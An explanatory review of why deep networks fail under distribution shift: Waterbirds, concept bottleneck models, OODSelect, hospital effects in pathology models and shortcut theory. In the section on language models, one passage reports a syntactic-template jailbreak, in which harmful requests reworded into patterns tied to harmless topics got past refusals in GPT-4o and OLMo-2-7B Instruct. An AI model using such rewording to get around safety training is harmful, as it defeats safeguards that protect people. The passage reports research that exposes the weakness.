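# Why deep networks fail on unfamiliar data, and whether explicit concepts help

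## What do distribution shift, end-to-end learning and concept structure mean?

Deep neural networks are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. They classify photographs, grade X-rays and answer questions, often very accurately on new examples that resemble the training set. They can be much less accurate on examples that differ from it, such as scans from another hospital. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on *distribution shift*. Some think networks would handle it better if they based their answers on explicit properties with human names, such as "striped wing" or "bone spur", instead of learning their own way to get from pixels to an answer.

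### Three ways for data to shift

A supervised learning problem has an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as the animal in it. Theorists treat the training examples as random draws from a joint probability distribution p(x, y). This distribution equals p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given that input. It also equals p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each label is and p(x|y) is how likely each input is given that label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes between training and test.

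In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. The labels still mean the same thing, but the pixels look very different from those in the training set. In *label shift*, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In the third kind of shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking a language model trained before 2023 which team Messi plays for, since the correct answer has changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

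That third kind of shift limits how robust any method can be. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a two-class problem in which the new p(y|x) is one minus the old. The inputs look the same, but the probabilities of the two labels are swapped, so a model that does well on the first task must do badly on the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states more generally that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label. A claim of robustness therefore needs a stated kind of shift, usually one where a person looking at the whole input would still give the old label.

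Papers use the term "concept shift" inconsistently. Many, including *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), use it for a change in p(y|x), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also gives "concept drift" as a synonym. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the arrival of classes that were absent from training. Neither meaning refers to human-readable concepts like "striped wing".

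New classes raise a separate problem, though. Data from the same source as the training set are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from a different source are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving model trained in sunny weather. On a snowy road, the model should still label cars correctly, which is OOD generalisation. A system that flags the snow and returns control to the driver without labelling the cars has detected the shift but not generalised to it. A deer on the road belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, so the model should reject it, which is OOD detection.

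A network that classifies well does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs well, either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They used a standard detection method, which scores each picture by how far its internal features lie from those of the training classes. The score barely separated dogs from the known classes, with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. The dispute over concepts and shift is mostly about generalisation, and detection scores do not settle it.

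### What ordinary training asks for

The usual recipe is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training examples and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong an output is, ERM picks the parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Each example counts equally, and no term in the sum concerns how the network reaches its answer.

An *end-to-end network* maps raw input directly to output, with no prescribed meaning for the layers in between. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of this kind that maps pixels to a severity score for knee arthritis. No layer is assigned to represent bone spurs, so a radiologist can't ask what the score would have been without a spur.

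ERM and end-to-end structure are often used together, but they are separate choices. ERM is a training objective, and engineers can use it to train a concept-based model too. They can also train an end-to-end network on a different objective, such as the loss on its worst-performing subgroup of examples. When an ordinary network fails under shift, either choice might be the cause, and a comparison that changes both at once can't show which.

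### Waterbirds: a spurious correlation built to order

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

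A rule that classifies the bird using only the background scores 95% on the training images and 50% on the test images, with zero on the two groups where bird and background disagree. The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it holds in the training data but not in general. A decision rule that relies on such a correlation is called a *shortcut*.

Of the three shifts, Waterbirds is a covariate shift, because the bird is in plain view and the same picture would always get the same label. Only the mix of the four bird-and-background combinations changes, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* would class as sub-population shift. For a network that relies on the background, however, the shift looks like the third and worst kind, because the relation between background and label has changed.

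Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 60.0%. *HSFM* (2026) writes this measure as WGA(f) = min_g Acc_g(f). The average can be much higher because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land are about 1.2% of that set, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose little more than a point of average accuracy.

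The network also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 awkward ones. It had fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that applied to new exceptions.

The 60% figure depends on the training setup. When the same researchers put a heavy penalty on large weights, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, and when they stopped training early it fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% throughout. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a higher ERM baseline, with 74.9% accuracy on the worst group and 98.1% on average. A claim that a method beats ERM on Waterbirds therefore means little unless we know which ERM baseline it was compared with. The few mismatched images in the training data also make a large difference. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026),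 ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 33.4% when they were left out.

Low scores on mismatched images suggest that a classifier relies on the background, and *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests this more directly. On 1,000 test images, its trained classifier was given either the bird region alone or the background alone. With only the background, it scored 90.6% and 97.3% on the two matched groups, but 30.3% and 34.5% on the mismatched ones. With the background blanked out, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The regions came from the model's own masks, so the separation is approximate. The classifier was itself concept-based, so concept structure can't be assumed to remove background cues by itself.

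Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to mean a correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tidal range and brightness at night, which move together because both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction. The paper's review of the machine-learning literature found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was something a human would not use, or did social harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Accuracy under shift helps show whether a correlation fails on new data, but a model can do well on that test using a cue that no biologist would endorse.

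### Concepts, prescribed or found

A *concept* here is a human-readable property that a named variable in the model represents. Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts for bird photographs, including wing colours and beak shapes. In their *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network predicts the concepts and a second part predicts the species from those predictions alone. A user can overwrite the value for "black wing" and see how the species prediction changes.

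Much research under the same heading instead looks for concepts inside a network that has already been trained. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) calls this approach *post-hoc* and the previous one *ante-hoc*. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a well-known post-hoc tool, the concept activation vector. A researcher collects pictures that show stripes and random pictures, records the network's internal activations on both sets, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights give a direction in the space of activations that stands for "striped".

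This takes little computation and leaves the network unchanged, but the network may not have learned the property. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers of this sort to a standard bird network, they got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks that had learned the concepts in training. The search can also find the wrong property. *SwordBench* (2026) looked for the land and water directions in networks trained on Waterbirds, but randomly sampled comparison images gave directions that tracked the birds. Isolating the scenery required comparing the same type of bird on both backgrounds.

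People can specify concepts in advance, or an algorithm can discover them without labels. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) discovers them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into recurring patterns, and treats these patterns as proxies for human concepts. Someone still has to work out what each pattern means. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for this kind of analysis, makes naming the patterns a separate step after discovery. A result about discovered patterns is therefore weak evidence about a model with a prescribed "bone spur" variable, even if both papers use the word "concept".

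### The case for concept structure

Advocates expect three benefits from building concepts into a model. The first is robustness, because a rule based on webbed feet and hooked beaks should still work when the background changes. The second is self-explanation, because the concepts used to make a prediction can also explain it. The third is continual learning. Networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new tasks, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and a stable vocabulary of concepts might let a model add knowledge without overwriting what it has.

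In an early argument for explicit concepts, *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning* (Chang, 2018) listed the main limits of deep learning as poor interpretability, poor transfer, an inability to adapt to context and a need for large amounts of labelled data, and proposed concept representations as the answer to all of them. Chang argued by analogy with education, where pupils who grasp concepts can apply them to new situations but those who memorise facts cannot. The analogy is suggestive but offers little support for a claim about neural networks. For continual learning, Chang used an existing method, iCaRL, which keeps stored examples of old classes and trains the updated network to reproduce its earlier outputs. Neither technique requires the classes to be human-readable concepts.

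Koh and colleagues tested part of this argument experimentally two years later. They claimed that people can explain and correct bottleneck models in terms radiologists use, and that these models can be more robust to covariate shift. They made no claim about continual learning.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) make the broadest recent case for explicit concepts in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*. They argue that end-to-end systems are mostly tailored to one task and need large datasets for it, which are very expensive to collect for robots and other physical agents. They propose a neuro-symbolic approach, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. The concept "orange", for example, pairs a learned vector, used to recognise orange objects, with a small program that specifies how "orange" combines with "cylinder" or "left of". They claim four advantages: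 data efficiency, generalisation to new combinations of familiar concepts, continual learning, and transfer to new tasks without retraining. Generalising to new combinations is only part of handling distribution shift. They don't list explanation as an advantage, although they call one of their systems interpretable.

Work from 2026 ties the benefits more closely. In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) fix a set of rule-based concepts for medical records so that a model's explanations keep their meaning while the model keeps learning. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) addresses *explanation drift*, a change in the cues a network relies on during later training, which accuracy scores can miss. If the network drifts onto a spurious cue, its performance can collapse when the data shift. The paper's remedy is to anchor the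 network to named attributes such as "curved beak".

A model can still satisfy one of the three claims and fail another. Suppose a bird classifier has a concept called "water in background" and relies on it heavily. Its explanation would be accurate and easy to read, but it would misclassify a gull in a forest. A black-box network, whose reasons nobody can read from its structure, might classify that gull correctly and retain every old skill. Robustness therefore needs a test of accuracy on shifted data, explanation needs a test of whether the stated concepts produced the output, and continual learning needs a test of accuracy on old tasks after the model has trained on new ones.

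## How badly do accurate models fail when the data change?

Sagawa and colleagues composed the Waterbirds photographs so that a shortcut would fail on them. Shifts that nobody designed also lower accuracy, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes by more than forty. An average can hide large groups of examples on which the models with the best in-distribution scores do worse than other models.

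### Four early measurements

The best-known measurements were made between 2018 and 2021, on networks that newer ones have long since overtaken. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They scored it by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Performance was significantly lower at other hospitals in three of the five comparisons they made.

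Recht and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, which is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Barbu and colleagues (2019) made much larger changes in their test set, ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects at odd angles, from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

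WILDS (2021) gathered datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and different groups of people. In its tumour-detection task, an ERM network's average accuracy fell from 93.2% on the hospitals in its training data to 70.3% on a new one.

Newer image models still lose accuracy under much milder changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine ordinary edits, such as compression and blurring, to images given to six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families. An effect that imitates frosted glass cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%.

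### Accuracy on the line

Although accuracy dropped on ImageNetV2, models that scored higher on the old test set also scored higher on the new one, so years of work on the old benchmark had produced real progress. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with other changes in the data, and it became known as *accuracy on the line*.

The formal version requires a single line to fit every model f:

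|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are the model's accuracies on ID and OOD data, a sets the slope, and ε is a small tolerance. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches out the accuracies near 0% and 100%, which brings the points for different models closer to a straight line. If a is positive, higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy.

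Researchers took this as good news because it meant engineers could make a model more robust just by making it more accurate on familiar data. The pattern also suggested that harmful shortcuts were rare. A shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so if models differed mainly in how much they used shortcuts, the best ID models would have been the worst OOD models.

However, the line describes how models rank, not how much accuracy they lose. The correlation could be perfect even if every model lost 20 points. The pattern also has exceptions. Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that the correlation is weak or negative on some real datasets when the comparison includes a more varied set of models.

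### Searching for the examples that break the pattern

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy often results from averaging over the whole test set. Their method, OODSelect, searches a standard OOD test set for a large subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower accuracy.

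For each dataset, they first train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same ID data. The models range from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to modern vision transformers, and also differ in pre-training and settings. They measure each model's ID accuracy on held-out examples. They then run every model on every OOD example and record the results in a matrix Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

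A selection vector s marks each OOD example with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Model i's accuracy on the kept examples is the average of its row of Z over those examples. OODSelect looks for the s that solves

minimise corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD^s), subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = S

where corr is the Pearson correlation across models, after the Φ⁻¹ transformation, and S is the chosen subset size. Checking every possible subset is infeasible. OODSelect therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)² for missing the target size, and improves s step by step with a standard optimiser.

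The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% are used to choose the best configuration, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%. A subset that depended on quirks of the first 60% would not give a negative correlation in the final 20%.

In the chest X-ray experiment, models learned from four public collections to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. The OOD test used a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60 in the paper's plot, though the results table gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. With 50,000 images, the correlation was −0.83.

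The effect varies widely between datasets. For each dataset, the table below shows the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, using figures from Salaudeen and colleagues. The last column gives the Spearman correlation, which compares only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| OOD test data | Examples selected | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
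|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments about other groups | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs, new collection | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
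| Terra Incognita wildlife, new camera | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS objects, photographs and art to sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

PACS shows almost no effect. The correlation is already around zero with 750 sketches, and the rank correlation is positive even for the best 250. The result for the subset with the most examples, from Camelyon's hospital 5, is also doubtful. Its Pearson correlation is clearly negative but its rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a minority of models account for the negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under rank correlation, which is true of the chest X-rays and the comments but not of every subset in the table.

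### Does selecting for a negative correlation guarantee one?

OODSelect looks for examples that make the correlation negative, and among tens of thousands of images, a few will always go against the trend by chance. A sceptic may therefore say that it was bound to find some.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees a large subset of this kind, and the results on PACS support this. They also compare their selected subsets with random ones of the same size. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays give a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set. Testing on held-out models also makes luck less plausible, because chance disagreements among one group of models shouldn't recur in another. The correlation changes in strength but stays negative when the search and the test use different families of models, such as ResNets and vision transformers. Selected subsets of different sizes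 also overlap more than independent random choices would.

Another control selects the examples that most models get wrong. If OODSelect only found hard or mislabelled images, these subsets should show the same reversal. Their correlations are mostly close to zero, but the small subsets are weak evidence because when every model misses every image, all the models have the same accuracy and no correlation can appear. On larger subsets, the hardest X-rays show a moderate negative correlation, reaching −0.44 at 7,500 images, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect.

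Label errors could explain part of the effect. Software extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from radiologists' reports, so some are wrong. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to answer "no finding" and be marked wrong. OODSelect would tend to select such images. The comparison with hard examples makes it unlikely that label errors explain the whole effect, but they could still explain it for some of the images.

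The chest X-rays come with patient information, which can be used to partly check whether the selected images have something in common. The share of X-rays with no finding was 39% in the subset and 38% in the full set. One category of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) was more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. These differences are modest, and none shows which cue the models relied on. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight.

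In the table, the negative correlation on 77% of the X-rays holds for their average, and many individual images in that subset may show no reversal. Accuracy can also stay above chance when the correlation is negative, as it does for every model on the selected Camelyon slides, though some models fall to chance or below on Terra Incognita. Because the method picks individual test examples whose labels are already known, doctors can't use it to decide whether a new patient belongs to the affected group.

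The result is still a reason not to infer from a positive correlation that models aren't using shortcuts. In CivilComments, the correlation is 0.98 overall but −0.96 on nearly half the examples. A concept-based model could likewise improve average OOD accuracy while doing worse on a large part of the test set, so a higher average wouldn't show that it is more robust.

### Pathology models and the hospital of origin

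Images of tissue allow a more direct test, because researchers know which hospital each image came from and can check whether a model's internal features reveal it. A *pathology foundation model* is a large network trained on unlabelled microscope images of tissue. It converts each small patch of a slide into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings for a task such as finding tumours. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, so patches from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease.

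*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) compared a tumour patch's embedding with those of patches from the same hospital and from another. The differences between hospitals were larger than the difference between tumour and normal tissue. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using embeddings from the model Phikon-v2 identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83%.

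A model can encode the hospital without this causing mistakes, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar embeddings. When it chose the wrong cancer type using Phikon-v2 embeddings, more than 95% of the closest patches with that wrong label came from the same hospital as the patch being classified. Chance would give 20%, so in these errors the classifier was in effect matching patches by hospital.

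This can do harm when hospitals send different mixes of cases. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, an article on the trade site analytica-world, describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had previously sent almost only healthy samples.

De Jong and colleagues summarised each model with a *robustness index*. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

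A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses the same name for a different formula. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced it with data covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It counts two kinds of neighbour: those with the same class but from another centre (SO), and those from the same centre but with another class (OS). The index is

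RI = SO / (SO + OS)

so it runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, as Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found robustness deficits in all 20.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, evaluated 20 pathology models on Camelyon and found that only 10% to 46% of the patches had an SO or OS neighbour within the range the new index examines. The index ignores the other patches, which differ from model to model. They proposed a measure that covers every patch by comparing its average distance to the nearest SO patches with its average distance to the nearest OS patches. For 13 of the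 20 models, the typical patch lay closer to tissue of the same class than to other tissue from the same hospital. But every model had some patches that lay closer to the tissue from the same hospital, ranging from 9% of the data for the best model to 99% for the worst.

Grisi and colleagues also found that they could identify both the hospital and tumour status almost perfectly from general features of the embeddings. A nearest-neighbour test identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over hospitals) of 0.91 to 1.00, and tumour status with 0.93 to 0.99. Training on tissue did not reliably reduce the influence of the hospital. DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, had a robustness index of 0.561 on this dataset, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

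A model that strongly encodes a nuisance feature can still generalise relatively well. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on Gleason grading, which classifies prostate tissue by growth pattern and helps doctors choose a treatment. They trained and tested classifiers on patches from either the same slide or different slides. Accuracy was 72% to 80% within a slide and 47% to 60% across slides, even though all the slides came from one hospital. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, encoded slide identity most strongly but also had the best accuracy on new slides. The benchmark has only nine slides, so small differences between models mean little, but all seven models lost about 20 percentage points or more.

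Robustness also depends on the kind of shift. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology models on eleven kinds of image change, including noise, blur and altered stains. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust, although it had performed very badly on differences between hospitals. They also grouped patches with similar embeddings and tested the models on groups that were missing from training. Mean AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. Part of the larger fall occurred because PanNuke's usual splits put images from the same patients in both training and test sets, which inflates the starting AUC. Larger models helped little, and there was no further gain above roughly 600 million parameters.

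Fine-tuning can remove much of the hospital signal without using human-readable concepts. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven models on images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners. Each model learned to match patches from the same location and to separate them from patches elsewhere on the tissue. The PathoROB index rose for all seven models, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2.

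Those gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. Results also improved on tests not used for that choice, including cancer classification on a separate collection and the prediction of gene activity from tissue. However, the confidence scores of several models became less reliable. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied another fine-tuning procedure to ten models and also reported improvements, but as of September 2026 its preprint did not describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

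### Small changes in wording for language models

Distribution shift is harder to measure in large language models because their training data are vast and often secret. A question that looks unfamiliar, or the answers to a benchmark, may have been in the training set. Researchers therefore change a question in ways that should not matter and check whether the model still answers correctly. Two studies of this kind tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger systems have since replaced those models, so the studies' error rates are not reliable estimates for current ones.

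*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Changing the numbers leaves the structure and difficulty the same, so a model that has learned the general rule should do equally well on every version.

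Most of the leading models they tested did not. Their accuracy varied widely between versions, and many scored close to zero on the problem despite high scores on standard benchmarks. The models often gave confident, plausible explanations for wrong answers. Control problems of a similar form showed that the models could read the sentences and handle the numbers. Models trained to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied between equivalent versions. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that the benchmark scores could be high because test questions leaked into the training data.

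*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more specific shortcut. If training questions about one topic often share a grammatical pattern, a model can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of the topic. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may then give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence of parts of speech.

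Researchers first produced the effect on purpose by training OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on artificial data in which particular grammatical patterns went with particular topics. They then found signs of it in models already in use, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Despite their safety training, OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o could also answer requests they would normally refuse when the requests were rewritten in a grammatical pattern that the models associated with harmless topics.

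## Why do networks learn cues that stop working?

A classifier trained on animal photos can learn to rely on the background because the background predicts the training labels better than the animal does. It is harder to explain why networks also use the background when the animal alone would be enough to predict the label.

### When the background is the better cue

Suppose a network must distinguish two equally common animals and gets two cues from each photograph. The animal's shape, as the network perceives it, indicates the right label 85% of the time, and the background 95% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, so a misleading shape doesn't change the chance that the background is also misleading.

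The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is how often the cue is right. Shape gets a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 and the background gets ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Because the background has the larger weight, the combined rule follows it whenever the two conflict. They conflict in 18.5% of the training photographs, and the background is right in about 77% of those. The best rule for the training data therefore gives the same answers as looking at the background alone.

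| Photographs | Best training rule (follows background) | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 95% | 85% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 85% |
| Link reversed (background right 5% of the time) | 5% | 85% |

Ignoring the background would raise the average loss that ERM minimises, so the training procedure is working as designed when the network relies on it. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because they would contain the same link between background and label.

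Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe a similar example with continuous cues. The rule that best fits the training data uses the spurious cue as long as the reliable one is noisy, and stops using it as the noise goes to zero. So this explanation fails when shape alone determines the label. Nagarajan et al. count Waterbirds among such tasks, yet networks trained with ERM still misclassify many of its birds on mismatched backgrounds.

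### Different rules with the same accuracy

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a shortcut with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

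The training labels don't favour shape over position. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source, so ordinary test accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. These models can behave very differently under shift, even if their training runs differed only in the random numbers used to start them.

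In the two-cue example, the data favour the background. But when several rules fit the data equally well, the rule a network learns depends on other details of training, which can be very small. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1. The curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x is almost the same in that range but very different between 1 and 2.

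Each network received x and one extra number calculated from x. Both networks fitted the training range well. When the extra number was x⁵, the network stayed close to the true curve between 1 and 2, with a root-mean-square error of 0.24. When it was x⁴, the network followed the wrong curve, and its error against the true one was 9.06. The extra number added no new information, but it made one of the two curves easier to learn.

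### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for causes that remain when the task is as easy as possible. In their tasks, the reliable cue determines the label, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes, and the background takes only two values. They analysed linear classifiers, which in the simplest case compute

score = w × shape + v × background

and answer according to whether the score is positive or negative. Training is by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If it runs forever on data that a straight boundary can separate, it approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

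In the simplest case, shape and background are each +1 or −1, shape always equals the label, and the classifier gives shape a weight w and background a weight v. An example whose background matches the label requires w + v ≥ 1, and one whose background doesn't match requires w − v ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the background as long as the data include at least one example of each kind, however rare the mismatched ones are.

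But some real animals are harder to recognise than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more training images, and they suspect this is because larger samples include rarer and harder cases. Matched examples far outnumber mismatched ones, so the hardest matched example is probably harder than the hardest mismatched one.

Suppose the hardest matched animal has a shape value of only 0.25 in the direction of its label, while every mismatched animal has a value of at least 1. The two requirements become

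0.25w + v ≥ 1 and w − v ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of w = 4. One that also uses the background needs only w = 1.6 and v = 0.6, which are the maximum-margin weights. This second classifier gets every training example right, including the mismatched ones. But a hard animal on the wrong background scores 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it misclassifies an animal that the shape-only classifier would get right.

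Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the mismatched examples by shape alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. In their simplified statement of the theorem, with backgrounds of ±1, the background weight satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example above, r is 0.25 and v is 0.6. As mismatched examples become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower limit on v rises towards 1. Swapping the background then changes the score by about 2, so a correct score of 1 becomes about −1. When r is close to 1, the upper limit forces v towards 0.

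The first experiment used handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background". The stronger the link between background and label in training, the more accuracy the maximum-margin classifier lost when the link was reversed. A ResNet trained on small photographs with an added line, whose colour hinted at the class, also lost about 10% or more of its accuracy when the test data shifted.

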